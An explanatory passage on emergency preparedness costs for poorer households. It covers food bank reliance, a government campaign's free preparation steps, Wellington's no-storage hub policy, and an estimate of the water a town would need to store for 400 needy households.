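Some households will find it harder than others to prepare for three days on their own. In the spring survey, the most common barrier was a lack of money, which 29% of people said might stop them from doing more to prepare. McRae (2026), in *How can you buy food to prepare for a crisis*, reports that many food banks struggle to provide enough food from week to week. A family that relies on a food bank can't set aside three days of canned food.

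The government's answer is that many steps are free, and that if those who can prepare do so, emergency services can concentrate on those who can't. The campaign's page, *Be ready for emergencies*, says that not everyone will be able to take every step. Filling clean bottles from the tap and writing phone numbers on a card cost almost nothing, but residents can't check in advance whether emergency services will concentrate on people who can't prepare. That promise is more believable in a town that has a list of who needs help and volunteers who have practiced using it.

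Wellington's policy of storing nothing at its hubs has the same weakness, because it works best where neighbors have full pantries. A town with many poor households should store some supplies itself. If the 400 households most in need average 1.5 people each, three days of drinking water for them is 5,400 liters. The water might cost $2,000 to $3,000 and would need replacing every year or two. It weighs 5.4 tonnes, so the volunteers will need a van.
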